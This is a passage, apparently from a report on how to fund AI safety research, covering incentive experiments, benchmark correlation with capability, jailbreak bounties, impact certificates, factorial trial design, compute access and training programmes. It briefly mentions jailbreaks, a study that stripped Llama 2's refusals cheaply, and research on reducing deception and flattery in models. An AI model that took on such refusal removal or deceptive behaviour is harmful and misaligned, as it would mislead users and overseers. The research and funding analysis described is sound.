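
The lemonade stand resembles safety research in that a known method gives decent results, while a better one may be very different. But profit captured everything that mattered in the game, and no safety score captures everything that matters in safety research. The experiment supports paying later, but it doesn't show that a funder should base pay on a flawed measure. The stakes were also small, as participants earned an average of $24 for an hour. The AEA RCT Registry lists a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for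 Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with an end date of April 2026.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects freely. At renewal, they submit their five best papers from the period and a short plan. If the institute doesn't renew them, it keeps paying for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. Its reviewers want preliminary results and are less forgiving of failure.

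Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute chose for the programme between 1993 and 1995. Because these scientists were already outstanding, they were compared with winners of prestigious early-career awards rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. The researchers gave more weight to award winners who resembled the Hughes scientists in earlier publications, funding and other characteristics, then compared how much each group's output changed. In this comparison, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number that were among the most cited 1% in their field and year.

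The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, after adjusting for the papers' age. This is useful evidence because merely picking rising stars would not obviously have led to more such failures. Their papers' topics also changed more than those of the comparison group.

The institute was more patient at first, ending about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent publications predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first.

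The comparison can't separate the effect of patient funding from the effect of more money. Hughes scientists had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They also got detailed feedback and prestige, and the selection committee may have chosen people who were about to try something new anyway. Gustavo Manso developed the theory that both studies tested, so confirmation by other researchers would be especially valuable.

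The results apply most directly to established safety researchers with a good record and a risky idea. They are much weaker evidence about newcomers, who make up a large share of the people the field wants to support. The Hughes scientists' output didn't pull ahead until four or five years after appointment. Machine-learning experiments are often faster than biological ones, but a funder who expects dangerous AI systems within three years may not have time for the same gains.

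### What a safety score would buy

A funder who wants to pay for results in AI safety would probably use benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether models do well on safety benchmarks because they are safer or because they are more capable. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score for each model. The score was the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer models, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation and −100%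 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
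| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to obtain harmful answers | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, math scores on the two main American college entrance tests correlate at about 82%. Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined largely measured capability.

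Suppose a funder offers AI labs $10,000 for each point gained on TruthfulQA. A lab trains a larger model for commercial reasons, and its score rises by eight points without any safety work. The funder pays $80,000 for a gain that would have happened anyway. A small research group that finds a way to add two points to an existing model gets $20,000. Most of the money would go to the labs with the most compute, and some of it might pay for more capability research.

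The benchmarks at the bottom of the table would create the opposite problem. Weak models do best on the biosecurity test because they know little biology, so a funder who paid for that score alone would reward developers for models that know less. A developer could also make a model resist harmful requests by having it refuse nearly everything. The funder would have to require that the model stay equally useful for legitimate work, and measure that too.

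A better contract would pay for the difference a method makes to one fixed model. This matters even for a measure that sounds unrelated to capability, such as the Brier score, which many researchers use to check whether a model's confidence is justified. In a simplified yes-or-no test, where a lower score is better, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the more accurate one gets the better score. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of about 96% with accuracy across language models. The score can still help a researcher compare two ways of adjusting the same model.

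Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such rules. They describe how image recognition researchers moved from measures that controlled for capability to ones that didn't. A funder can enforce the rules more strongly than an informal norm can, because it can refuse to pay unless an independent tester runs the same model with and without the method. It could also keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

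A correlated benchmark can still be useful. Developers may want to know whether a model repeats common falsehoods, even if larger models do better. But the funder has less reason to pay for an improvement that is likely to happen anyway. GPQA is also a slightly unfair example, because it was designed for experiments in which people supervise a model that can answer questions they can't. A researcher could learn something about supervision from those experiments without raising the model's GPQA score.

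The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so a funder should recalculate the correlations, which change over time, before using them in a contract. For example, Ren and colleagues think that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct but now mostly track capability. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a test measures anything important.

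### Bounties for reported flaws

Paying for results is easier to defend when the results are hard to fake. AI labs offer bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their systems, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it should refuse. Typically, the lab publishes what counts as a flaw, the reporter shows how to reproduce it, and both keep the details private while the lab works on a fix. The lab pays more for more serious flaws. It can run the attack itself, so it doesn't need to judge the reporter's record or methods.

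A bounty is also less likely than a fixed benchmark to go out of date, because people seeking the bounty will adapt their attacks to the current model. Ren and colleagues found that scores on collections of old adversarial questions tended to track capability, while scores on attacks designed to break a model's safeguards did not.

The rules still determine what people look for. If a lab pays $1,000 for every working jailbreak, someone who finds one trick could submit ten variations in an afternoon and earn $10,000, while someone who spends a month finding a new kind of weakness gets $1,000. Paying once for each underlying cause would help, although the lab would then have to decide which reports share a cause. The lab might also be tempted to exclude flaws that would be expensive to fix or embarrassing to admit, so an outside referee would make the scheme more credible.

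An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a system is safe. If finding a flaw takes 200 hours and skilled people can earn $100 an hour elsewhere, they give up $20,000 in earnings to search for it. Few would do that for a $5,000 bounty, even if they were sure to succeed. The lab could raise the bounty in steps and record how many people tried and for how long. If nobody succeeds after thousands of hours of skilled work, that is much stronger evidence of safety than a small bounty going unclaimed.

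Bounties pay for finding flaws, not for understanding or fixing them. They suit problems where one example is valuable and easy to check. Submissions to the AI Security Institute's bounties for new ways of testing models are harder to judge, since a test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

### Paying once the result is known

A funder who offers retroactive prizes, as the Corrigibility Research Fund does, doesn't have to choose a measure in advance. Experts who judge finished work can consider the checks, failed experiments and shared software that a benchmark doesn't measure, and researchers have no published formula to exploit. But the prizes are paid only after the work is done, so researchers need other income until then.

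Impact certificates are meant to give researchers money before their results can be rewarded. A certificate is a claim on any later reward for a project. The researcher sells it to an investor and lives on the money. If the project turns out well, a funder buys the certificate from the investor. The investor bears the risk of failure and has a reason to look for promising projects that grantmakers have missed.

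Suppose a project costs $30,000 and has a one-in-five chance of producing work for which a funder would pay $200,000. The certificate is worth $40,000 on average, so an investor could buy it for $30,000 and expect to profit. But if the investor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the funder will still be buying when the work is done, the average falls to $20,000 and the project gets no money. A funder who wants certificates to work has to promise a budget in advance, and probably has to buy several certificates before investors believe the promise.

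Certificates can also make harmful projects profitable for investors. Suppose the same project has another one-in-five chance of doing $500,000 of damage, perhaps by publishing a method that helps people misuse AI models. Society would lose $60,000 on average, because the expected harm is $100,000 and the expected benefit is $40,000. The investor can't lose more than the purchase price, so the certificate still looks profitable. To remove that incentive, the funder would have to consider what could have gone wrong and pay less for a lucky success. That is hard to judge after a good result, and the investor has to trust the funder to do it consistently.

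### When to pay for a number and when to fund people for years

A funder can reasonably tie pay to a number when an outsider can check the result, the researcher can't raise the number by taking a shortcut, and it captures almost everything of value in the work. Finding a planted backdoor or a working jailbreak nearly meets these conditions, as does maintaining a set of standard tests if someone checks their quality. Paying for a higher benchmark score is riskier, but may be worth trying for a short project with a fixed model, secret questions and a separate test of usefulness.

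Several years of salary are usually a better choice for research with an uncertain direction. The funder would judge the researcher's record before funding starts, allow changes of topic, and use the first review mainly to give advice. A later review could look at a few of the researcher's best pieces of work instead of counting papers. Ederer and Manso's results suggest that an unconditional salary can lead to careless exploration, so the later review should have consequences.

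Compensation for failure need not cost much. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year. A five-year appointment costs $1 million, and two further years at full pay would add $400,000 for anyone whose appointment isn't renewed. If the funder ended 16% of appointments, as the Howard Hughes institute did at its first review, this would add an average of $64,000 per researcher, or about 6%. The larger risk is choosing the wrong person, because the funder would wait years before finding out. It may be better to start a newcomer without a record on a one-year grant for a clearly defined project, then offer a longer appointment if the work is good.

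## Testing whether money and other inputs work better together

A grant can fail because the researcher lacked something else, such as a supervisor or enough computing time. An evaluator who compared funded and unfunded researchers would see little difference and might conclude that money doesn't help. To find out whether money helps when researchers also have the missing input, the evaluator needs four groups: people who get both inputs, only the money, only the other input, or neither.

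### The four-cell test

Money and compute each raise the effect of the other, and so are complementary, if this sum is above zero:

output with both − output with money alone − output with compute alone + output with neither.

The statistical interaction between money and compute is the gain from money for people who have the compute minus the gain for people who don't. If it is negative, the inputs are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful.

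Suppose a research group has one unit of money (M) and one of compute (C), and a funder can raise either or both to four units. Whether money and compute work better together depends on how the group turns them into research.

| Output | Neither raised | Money alone | Compute alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(M × C) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The smaller of M and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
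| M + C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| The larger of M and C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −3 |

In the top row, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Increasing either input alone raises output, but the gain is larger when the other input increases too. If output is the smaller of M and C, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3, and increasing only one input doesn't raise output. For example, a group might need one processor for every researcher, so extra processors would sit idle until it hired more researchers.

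An average effect can hide these differences. If output is √(M × C), money adds 1 without the extra compute and 2 with it, an average of 1.5. If output is the smaller of the two, money adds 0 without the extra compute and 3 with it, which also averages 1.5. In the bottom row, money adds 3 without it and 0 with it, so the average is again 1.5. A funder who knew only the average couldn't tell whether money alone would add 1, 0 or 3.

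The answer also depends on whether the evaluator measures absolute or percentage changes in output. With √(M × C), the extra money doubles output whether or not the group also gets more compute, so percentage changes would show no interaction. A funder who wants the most research for its budget should usually look at absolute changes, and should choose the measure before seeing the results.

Researchers can also use cash to buy compute, which can shrink the interaction between the two. Suppose output is √(staff × compute), and a group starts with one unit of each, at the same price. Given three units of cash, the group would buy enough of each to have 2.5 units of both, and produce 2.5. Three units of free compute alone would raise output to 2, and both gifts together would raise it to 4. The interaction is then 4 − 2.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, half what it was when money could pay only for staff.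 Good supervision is harder to buy, so a trial of cash and supervision might find a stronger interaction than one of cash and compute.

### Grants and bonuses in Tanzanian schools

The clearest experiment on this question took place in Tanzanian primary schools. In *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education*, Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues (2019) tested whether the schools needed more money, more effort from teachers, or both. Both seemed to be lacking, according to *More School Resources, Better Teacher Incentives, or Both to Improve Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials. The youngest classes had one mathematics textbook for every five children. On a given day, nearly a quarter of teachers were absent and pupils got about two hours of teaching, less than half the scheduled time.

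The researchers picked 350 mostly rural public schools in ten districts and divided them at random into four groups. Twaweza, an East African civil society organisation, ran the programmes in 2013 and 2014. It sent 70 schools a grant of 10,000 shillings ($6.25) per pupil and let the head teacher and school board decide how to spend it. In another 70, it paid teachers a bonus based on test results. A third group of 70 got both, and the remaining 140 got neither.

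For each pupil in the first three grades who passed a test in mathematics, English or Kiswahili, the teacher of that subject earned 5,000 shillings (about $3) and the head teacher earned 1,000. A teacher with an average number of pupils could earn up to 125% of a month's salary.

Twaweza based the bonuses on its own tests. The researchers gave separate tests, which did not affect the bonuses, to ten pupils from each of the three grades in every school. The table shows the effects after two years, in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

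| Programme | Tests with no money attached | Tests that decided bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Grant alone | No effect | Not tested |
| Bonus alone | No effect | Mathematics 0.17, Kiswahili 0.12, English 0.12 |
| Grant and bonus | Mathematics 0.20, Kiswahili 0.21, English 0.18 | Mathematics 0.25, Kiswahili 0.23, English 0.22 |

All four groups can be compared only on the tests without money attached, because Twaweza didn't give the bonus tests in schools that received only a grant. J-PAL reports that, on the tests without money attached, the effect of both programmes together was over five times the sum of their separate effects. This ratio is imprecise because the sum is close to zero, so a small error in it would change the ratio a lot. The difference is more informative. If both programmes together added about 0.20 and the separate effects summed to less than 0.04, the interaction was at least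 0.16. Mbiti and colleagues found that the interaction was statistically significant.

The grants reached the schools. Total spending per pupil rose by 4,700 shillings, from a base of 5,200, and schools spent about 65% of the grant on textbooks and teaching aids. They saved around 30%, perhaps because they didn't know what the government would give them once the programme ended. Schools and households also cut some of their other education spending. On these rounded figures, this crowding out came to roughly 2,300 shillings per pupil, almost a quarter of the grant. Spending still nearly doubled, so crowding out can't fully explain why test scores didn't move.

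The researchers suggest that the bonuses got teachers to work harder and the books made their extra work more effective. In schools with both programmes, the bonus for passing doesn't seem to have led teachers to neglect other subjects or the weakest pupils. Science scores rose in these schools although teachers earned no bonus for them, and pupils who had started with lower scores gained more than the rest.

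Even when two inputs work better together, buying only one can be more cost-effective. Judging by the bonus tests, raising a pupil's score by 0.1 standard deviations cost $3.38 with bonuses alone and $3.69 with both programmes. J-PAL concludes that spending the whole budget on bonuses might be at least as cost-effective as paying for both. The combination looks better on the tests without money attached, because bonuses alone didn't raise scores on them. Some of the gain on the bonus tests may have come from pupils trying harder on an official test day, since most schools also used those tests as their end-of-year exams.

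The Tanzanian government responded by adopting only the grants, which it sent directly to schools from January 2016. Sending them directly was reasonable because only about 60% of the money had been reaching schools through local governments. But grants alone had no effect in the trial, so there was no reason to expect the policy to raise test scores.

### What carries over to AI safety

The trial shows that an input can still be worth funding even if it does nothing alone. Another year of grants without bonuses would probably have produced another disappointing result and made the schools look incapable of using money. An AI safety funder could likewise conclude that stipends don't help newcomers when the problem is that nobody is supervising them. A small research group that isn't sure of next year's funding also has the same reason as the schools to save part of a grant, and an evaluator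 who checked too early would miss what that money later paid for.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI safety research. Mbiti and colleagues could measure learning with independent tests because the questions had known answers, but nobody has a set of known answers for checking a new method of detecting deceptive models. Averaging scores across 30 pupils per school also evened out much of the luck in individual results. A research grant often supports one or two people, whose output over two years may depend on whether a single idea works.

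Unlike the schools, research groups may also be competing to publish first. A school in one district could improve without making another's lessons less valuable. But if a funder gives more compute to one of two groups working on the same problem, that group may publish first and take the credit. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the benefit of compute, because the difference between them would include the other group's loss.

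The Tanzanian teachers already had jobs, and the bonus gave them a reason to use their time differently. A safety funder often has to find a researcher first, and once hired, that researcher may work hard without a bonus. The trial is therefore better evidence about combining resources with effort than about combining money with compute or supervision.

### Programmes that already combine support for scientists

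No published trial appears to have compared scientists given research funding, another kind of support, both, or neither. AI safety funders offer several kinds of support, such as the Alignment Project's grants, compute and advice, but they don't allocate them in a way that would separate their effects.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for proposals that closes on 31 October 2026, comes closer. Applicants can ask for grants, compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, or for only some of these. But because applicants choose what to ask for, comparing those who made different choices would bring back selection bias. An applicant who asks for money and no compute may already have a university cluster, or may be planning work that needs very little compute.

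Researchers can also get compute without cash. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company behind the Tinker service for training models, offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. A salaried academic could start using the credits at once, while an independent researcher with no income might not be able to use them. A funder could learn something about whether cash and compute work better together by offering stipends to a random half of the people who win credits like these.

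### Running a two-by-two trial on research grants

An experiment with these four groups is called a two-by-two factorial design. The Foresight Institute could run one among applicants who ask for both money and compute. Reviewers would reject the poor proposals as usual, then sort the remaining applicants into sets of four with similar records and topics. In each set, a random draw would give one applicant both money and compute, one only money, one only compute and one neither.

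The group that gets neither money nor compute is the hardest to defend to applicants, and the group that gets only compute may produce a trivial result. If the people in that group have no income, money and compute will appear complementary simply because researchers need money to live on. The funder could avoid both problems by giving everyone a basic stipend and using the draw to allocate extra money and extra compute. Fewer people would drop out, but the trial would measure the effect of a more generous grant rather than the effect of the basic stipend.

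The funder should give compute as credits that recipients can't sell, and should record how much of their cash recipients spend on compute. It shouldn't forbid such spending if its normal grants allow it, because the trial would then test a kind of grant the funder doesn't normally offer. People who share an office or a supervisor should get the same package, since otherwise they will share the compute or the advice. Two groups racing to solve the same problem should also get the same package. Both rules leave fewer units that can be randomized independently, which makes the trial less precise.

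Experts should score the finished work without knowing who got which package. They should include everyone who entered the draw and give a low score to those who produced nothing, because leaving out people who quit would hide one of the main ways a package can fail.

The funder should then publish the averages for all four groups along with the interaction. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found 27 factorial experiments in five leading economics journals, and 19 of them used an analysis that ignored interactions. Leaving out the interaction makes each input's effect look more precise, but it is valid only if the interaction is zero.

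A World Bank blog post on their work describes the tempting shortcut of testing for an interaction and dropping it from the analysis if it isn't statistically significant. In a small trial, this test will usually miss even a large interaction, so researchers who took the shortcut would report an average effect for money, such as the 1.5 in the example above, even though money alone might do nothing.

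### What a round of 60 grants could show

An interaction is harder to measure than the average effect of one input because the evaluator has to compare four small groups instead of two large ones. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic. Suppose N researchers are divided equally among the four groups and their results have a standard deviation of σ.

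To estimate the average effect of money, the evaluator compares the N/2 researchers who got it with the N/2 who didn't. The standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction uses four averages, each from only N/4 researchers, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect requires four times as many researchers as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting an interaction half that size requires 16 times as many.

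The more strongly the inputs rely on each other, the smaller the sample needed to detect their interaction. If output is √(M × C), the interaction of 1 is two thirds of the average effect of 1.5, and detecting it takes nine times the sample needed to detect the average effect. If output is the smaller of M and C, which is the most extreme kind of complementarity, the interaction is twice the average effect, and the same sample is enough for both.

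Multiplying each standard error by 2.8, as in the earlier power calculation, gives the smallest effects that a trial could reliably detect.

| Researchers in the trial | Average effect of one input (standard deviations) | Interaction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| 180 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 784 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3,136 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first row shows one round the size of the Alignment Project's, with 15 people in each group. If neither input did anything alone, the interaction would be detectable only if both together lifted the average researcher above about 93% of those who got neither. The AI Security Institute could have done slightly better by giving each package to 20 grantees and using its 41 unsuccessful shortlisted applicants as the group that got neither. The smallest detectable interaction would then have been about 1.17 standard deviations, which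 is still implausibly large.

Detecting an interaction of 0.40 standard deviations would take about 13 rounds of 60 researchers. If the interaction were only as large as the effect Jacob and Lefgren estimated for an NIH grant, a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial would need around 12,500 researchers, probably far more than work in the whole field. Medical trials also need much larger samples to detect smaller interactions. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes of 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

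A statistically significant interaction in a small trial would also be misleading. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. The estimated interaction would reach significance only if chance inflated it, and significant estimates are on average more than three times too large. With 60 researchers, a significant estimate of a true interaction of 0.36 standard deviations would typically be about 1.2. A funder who believed that figure might start bundling expensive compute with every grant.

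A funder with only 60 grants could test just whether supervision helps funded researchers, by funding all 60 projects and drawing lots to decide which 30 also get a supervisor. The smallest detectable effect would be 0.72 standard deviations, half that for the interaction, and nobody would lose a grant. This wouldn't show that money and supervision work better together, because supervision might help unfunded researchers just as much. But a funder that has already decided to give grants mainly needs to know whether to add supervision.

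Testing the interaction itself would be more realistic with very small grants, such as BlueDot Impact's rapid grants. Suppose a funder randomly assigned 1,180 applicants, about as many as BlueDot has funded, to four equal groups that received a $3,000 grant, ten hours of mentoring, both or neither. The grants would cost $1.77 million, and the mentoring would take 5,900 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. The trial could detect an interaction as small as about 0.33 standard deviations, or about 16 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome such as whether someone is still doing safety research a year later. An interaction that large would be surprising for so little money and advice, and the result might not hold for grants big enough to pay a salary.

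## Compute, supervision and training as limits on safety research

A funder that makes 60 grants a year can't run a trial large enough to show which inputs depend on each other, but it can look for signs of what its grantees lack. An input is a bottleneck for a research group if a little more of that input alone would let the group do more or better work. For example, a group may need more compute if its researchers wait two days to start each experiment, but it has enough if its processors sit idle every weekend.

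A funder could find out which resource grantees need most by offering each successful applicant an extra $20,000, to be taken as compute, a research assistant's pay or a senior adviser's time. This would reveal more than asking them what they need, because nearly everyone would like more of everything. If most take the compute, it is probably the scarcest of the three at current prices. Newcomers may choose badly, though, since a researcher who has never had good supervision may not notice they lack it.

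### Which experiments need powerful models

A lot of safety research uses small models that anyone can download. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each training run took about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although these were probably still far smaller than the labs' best models.

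Training a new model from scratch takes much longer. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked anyone proposing a more transparent model design to build something at least as good as Pythia, a family of open research models. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long that would take on university equipment by timing a few training steps and extrapolating to a full run.

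| Size of Pythia model | Four A100 chips | Eight A100 chips | Eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Other experiments need access to a powerful model but not a copy of it. A researcher who wants to know whether models hide dangerous abilities has to study one that is capable enough to hide them. Usually the researcher can send the model questions over the internet and pay the lab for each use. Open Philanthropy offered grants to cover these fees and expected to approve some of them faster than its other grants.

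Some experiments need a lab's permission. In their final experiment, Chen and colleagues used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. An outside group couldn't have bought access to that version with a larger grant. When a study is limited mainly by this kind of access, a funder can do more by negotiating with the lab than by giving the researcher money.

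### What universities have

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four chips for a few days per experiment, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for a chip to become available. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four chips made for video games.

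The survey is old for this field, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, without targeting safety researchers. But the equipment they describe would be enough for many safety projects. Chen and colleagues scored about 150 methods for each kind of bad behaviour, which comes to 75 hours of training on one H200. Even if an older A100 took three times as long, four of them would finish in less than three days. The same four chips would need almost six months to train the largest Pythia model in the table. A funder therefore has to look at the planned experiment before deciding that an academic needs more compute.

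The funder should also compare the cost of renting chips with the cost of buying them. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price leaves out electricity and technicians, but buying is probably still cheaper for a group that uses its chips constantly. Credits suit a group that needs a lot of compute for a month.

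Public supercomputers have mostly served the universities that were probably best equipped already. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time.

It is unclear how much academics' research improves when they get more compute. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), institutions with more processing power tended to publish more papers on large general-purpose models and to get more citations per paper. But strong researchers attract both citations and equipment, so this correlation doesn't show what giving researchers more compute would do. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches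 the conclusion in its title after looking at papers from leading conferences on language processing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contains a forecast that wider access to compute will do little to close the research gap between companies and universities. A safety funder has an easier task than closing that gap, because it only has to give its grantees enough compute for the experiments they plan.

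### Shared clusters and free credits

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends computing time to safety researchers. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, the cluster has 256 A100 chips, which would have cost about $4.9 million at the 2024 price that Khandelwal and colleagues give. By CAIS's count, the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024. CAIS counted 77 papers for that year alone in its *Center for AI Safety 2024 Year in Review*.

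These counts don't show how many of the papers would have existed without the cluster. For one paper on CAIS's list, researchers made Meta's Llama 2 model stop refusing almost all harmful instructions. The result came up in the US Congress, and CAIS notes that anyone could repeat it for a few hundred dollars. A project that cheap could probably have gone ahead on rented chips. Another listed paper is about detecting malware on Android phones, which is useful but which most funders wouldn't count as AI safety research.

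CAIS tries to keep capability research off its cluster. Its *New Project Approval Form* excludes projects that make models safer only by making them more capable. CAIS staff have to approve each new project, so lending compute also takes up the time of people who can judge research.

CAIS now accepts new outside users only if they have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This saves staff time, but new users get cash and compute together, so comparing them with other researchers won't separate their effects. CAIS could learn more by drawing lots for priority in the queue whenever demand exceeds supply. Everyone would still get some computing time, and CAIS could check whether the researchers who got theirs first produced better work. A lab that gives outsiders free use of its models could draw lots for starting dates too.

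### What training programmes cost

Several non-profits train people who want to enter AI safety research. MATS places them with experienced researchers for about three months. ARENA teaches technical skills in a five-week course in London. AI Safety Camp is remote and puts newcomers into small teams, each with a research lead.

AI Safety Camp is by far the cheapest of the training programs with published costs. It planned to spend $313,000 on its tenth edition and guessed that 165 people would take part, which is about $1,900 each. MATS gave each fellow in summer 2026 a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, and also paid for housing, meals, travel and a research manager, so its full cost per fellow must be well above $27,000.

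To compare programmes, a funder needs the cost of each additional researcher:

cost per participant / increase in the chance that a participant becomes a safety researcher.

Suppose AI Safety Camp raises a participant's chance of becoming a safety researcher by 5 percentage points. At $1,900 a participant, each additional researcher then costs $1,900 / 0.05 = $38,000. MATS costs $27,000 a fellow, so it would have to raise the chance by 71 points to match that figure. MATS could still be the better choice if its fellows go on to do much better research, or if AI Safety Camp raises the chance by only 1 point.

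AI labs run fellowships too. Chen did the August 2026 study as an Anthropic Fellow, working with a researcher at the company and using a version of Claude that outsiders couldn't use. An evaluator comparing lab fellows with MATS fellows would struggle to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the access.

### What happened to the participants

In early 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of about 157 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, a total of 78%. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

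MATS now reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. It had begun looking up alumni's jobs from public information, and if the 80% figure relies on this method, it avoids the problem of missing replies. But such a placement rate can include people without a regular job. MATS found that 61% of the 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension in 2024 were working full time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 17% had not found employment. If many independent researchers live on grants, one funder's placement rate may depend on another funder's grants.

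A later survey is even harder to use. Its 123 respondents chose whether to take part, and successful people were more likely to reply, according to the analysis of MATS alumni based on it. That analysis is also inconsistent. Its table shows improved skills as the most common benefit, with 32 mentions against 24 for professional connections, but its text describes skills as less common than connections. In one group of 18 alumni, 94% supposedly worked at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI lab.

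Participants' opinions about the programme's effects are no more reliable. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but someone who thought there was only a small chance of this could honestly answer "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which people can write without a fellowship.

ARENA's evidence is participants' ratings of themselves before and after its course. The 29 participants in early 2026 raised their average rating of their own skill in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10. They estimated that learning the whole four-week course alone would have taken 9.4 weeks. If they were right, ARENA saved them a total of about three years of study, before subtracting the teachers' time. But at least some would have studied alone, and people who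 have just enjoyed a course may overestimate what they learned. Their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose only from 8.3 to 8.7, which isn't surprising because ARENA selects people who are already committed.

Both programmes could get a better comparison group from applicants who were offered a place but couldn't come. ARENA offered places to 34 of about 370 applicants, and nine of the 34 couldn't come. Nine is too few for a comparison, but ARENA could track such people over several rounds. They may still differ from participants, for example because they had just started a new job.

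MATS has more data. In summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants for around 120 places, and its mentors ranked the finalists. An evaluator could follow the applicants who narrowly missed an offer, as Jacob and Lefgren did with medical grants. But with about 100 mentors, many take only one fellow, and their second choice may be noticeably weaker than their first. MATS could ask each mentor to name two candidates who seem equally good and draw lots between them. Following 120 winners and 120 losers could detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in how many were doing safety research two years later, if the rate were around half. That is a large effect, but a programme costing this much should probably have one.

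### Are mentors scarcer than money?

Many people in the field think that a shortage of experienced supervisors now limits it more than a shortage of money. MATS reached this conclusion after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It argues that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire very selectively and promising candidates can't get in. Mentors also often have only one or two hours a week for scholars.

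MATS is an interested party because it supplies mentoring, and 23 interviews are a small sample. Its long queue of applicants doesn't show which resource is scarce. Each place needs a stipend, compute, housing and a mentor, and MATS might turn people away because it lacks any one of them.

There is also some evidence against the claim. Between the winter of 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS mentors rose about fivefold, from 20 to about 100, while the number of participants only about doubled, from 63 to about 120. Some of the newer mentors may share a participant or have little time, but the supply of willing supervisors was clearly not fixed. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said that other participants had added at least a significant part of the programme's value, and 72% said the same of mentors. A funder can provide peers by paying for a shared office.

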